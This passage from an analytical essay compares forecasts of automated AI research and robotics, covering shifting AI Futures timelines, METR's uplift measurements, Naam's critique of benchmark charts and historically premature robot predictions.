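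Lee puts more weight on what robots cost and how easy they are to repair. He would move his dates earlier if these improved faster than he expected. Cotra, for her part, would push back her dates for the robot route if general-purpose robot control stagnated. (Her other route, through tiny biological machines, might give no warning in robot sales at all.)

Lee believes that humanoids are the key sign that the dependence is ending, while Cotra would take progress from any kind of robot as evidence. If a fab replaced nine-tenths of its technicians with specialised machines over the next three years while humanoids remained rare, Cotra would say that her forecast was on track, and Lee would say that the remaining technicians were still essential.

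Both could be right, because the fab would need far fewer people but would still need some. Cotra's proposed count of how many people the AI stack needs would show progress more clearly than robot sales do. She would want to know when the number fell to a million, 100,000, 10,000 and 1,000. A fall from the tens of millions she guesses today to one million would suggest that companies were automating quickly. It would not show that the last thousand jobs were about to go, so Lee's sign is still worth watching for those.

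### How earlier forecasts of automated research have done

The AI Futures group has published often enough for others to check its record. In April 2025, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) reported a substantial chance of superhuman coders by 2027. The group's new model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one. In January 2026, the Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg covered the change under the headline *Унищожаването на човечеството от изкуствения интелект се отлага* ("The destruction of humanity by artificial intelligence is postponed").

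After postponing their dates, forecasters soon moved them earlier. By April, Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November, Eli Lifland moved his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027. The milestones differ slightly, but dates that move by three years within one year, in both directions, shouldn't inspire much confidence in any one of them.

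Some of the movement came from better methods. The group used to extrapolate the length of task that AI can complete, although nobody knew what length would amount to full automation. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, said they now preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. They assume that uplift minus one keeps doubling, so an engineer who works twice as fast with AI would work 3, 5 and then 9 times as fast after successive doublings. This is closer to what they want to predict, but it depends on estimates of uplift, which have been poor. The AI Futures Project admits that AI 2027's estimate of uplift for early 2025 was too high. AI 2027 came out before a METR trial found that AI tools slowed down experienced programmers.

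More recently, forecasters have underestimated progress instead. Mowshowitz reports that Kokotajlo had put the probability of progress as fast as METR found at only about 4 per cent, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, against METR's central estimate of about 1.9. The AI Futures group estimates that the acceleration is now five months ahead of its 2025 scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute also says that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

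The agreement among November's forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks, because several forecasters were reacting to the same heavily redacted report and many discuss their work with one another. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a small circle of people whose premises are still hotly contested, and quotes Cotra's call for "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

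Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* offers some evidence against these forecasts by comparing them with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than either AI 2027 or METR's trend would predict. Naam thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to mark them, which is a reasonable explanation for at least part of the gap. However, four months is a short period, and the tasks in such records depend on which ones employees think to give to AI. Naam also had little comparable data from Anthropic, the company where METR found the acceleration.

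Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI", roughly a system as capable as Nobel laureates across most fields, would arrive by early 2027. Greenblatt wrote for Redwood Research that this was about 6 per cent likely, although he thought such a system was more likely than not to arrive within ten years.

### How earlier forecasts of robots have done

Forecasts of physical automation have mostly been too early. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis by the following year, but none were carrying passengers by then. Lee's expectations for Starship's delivery robots were much more modest but still too high.

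This record supports Lee but doesn't justify his median of 50 years. It shows that people underestimate how long it takes to turn a working robot into a large, reliable service run by people. None of those forecasters could have tested what would happen if AI did most of the engineering.

Researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey expected machines to be able to wire a new house before they could prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals. They gave even odds of the first within 17 years and the second within 22. Three years later, AI had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, but nobody seems to have shown a robot that can wire a house.
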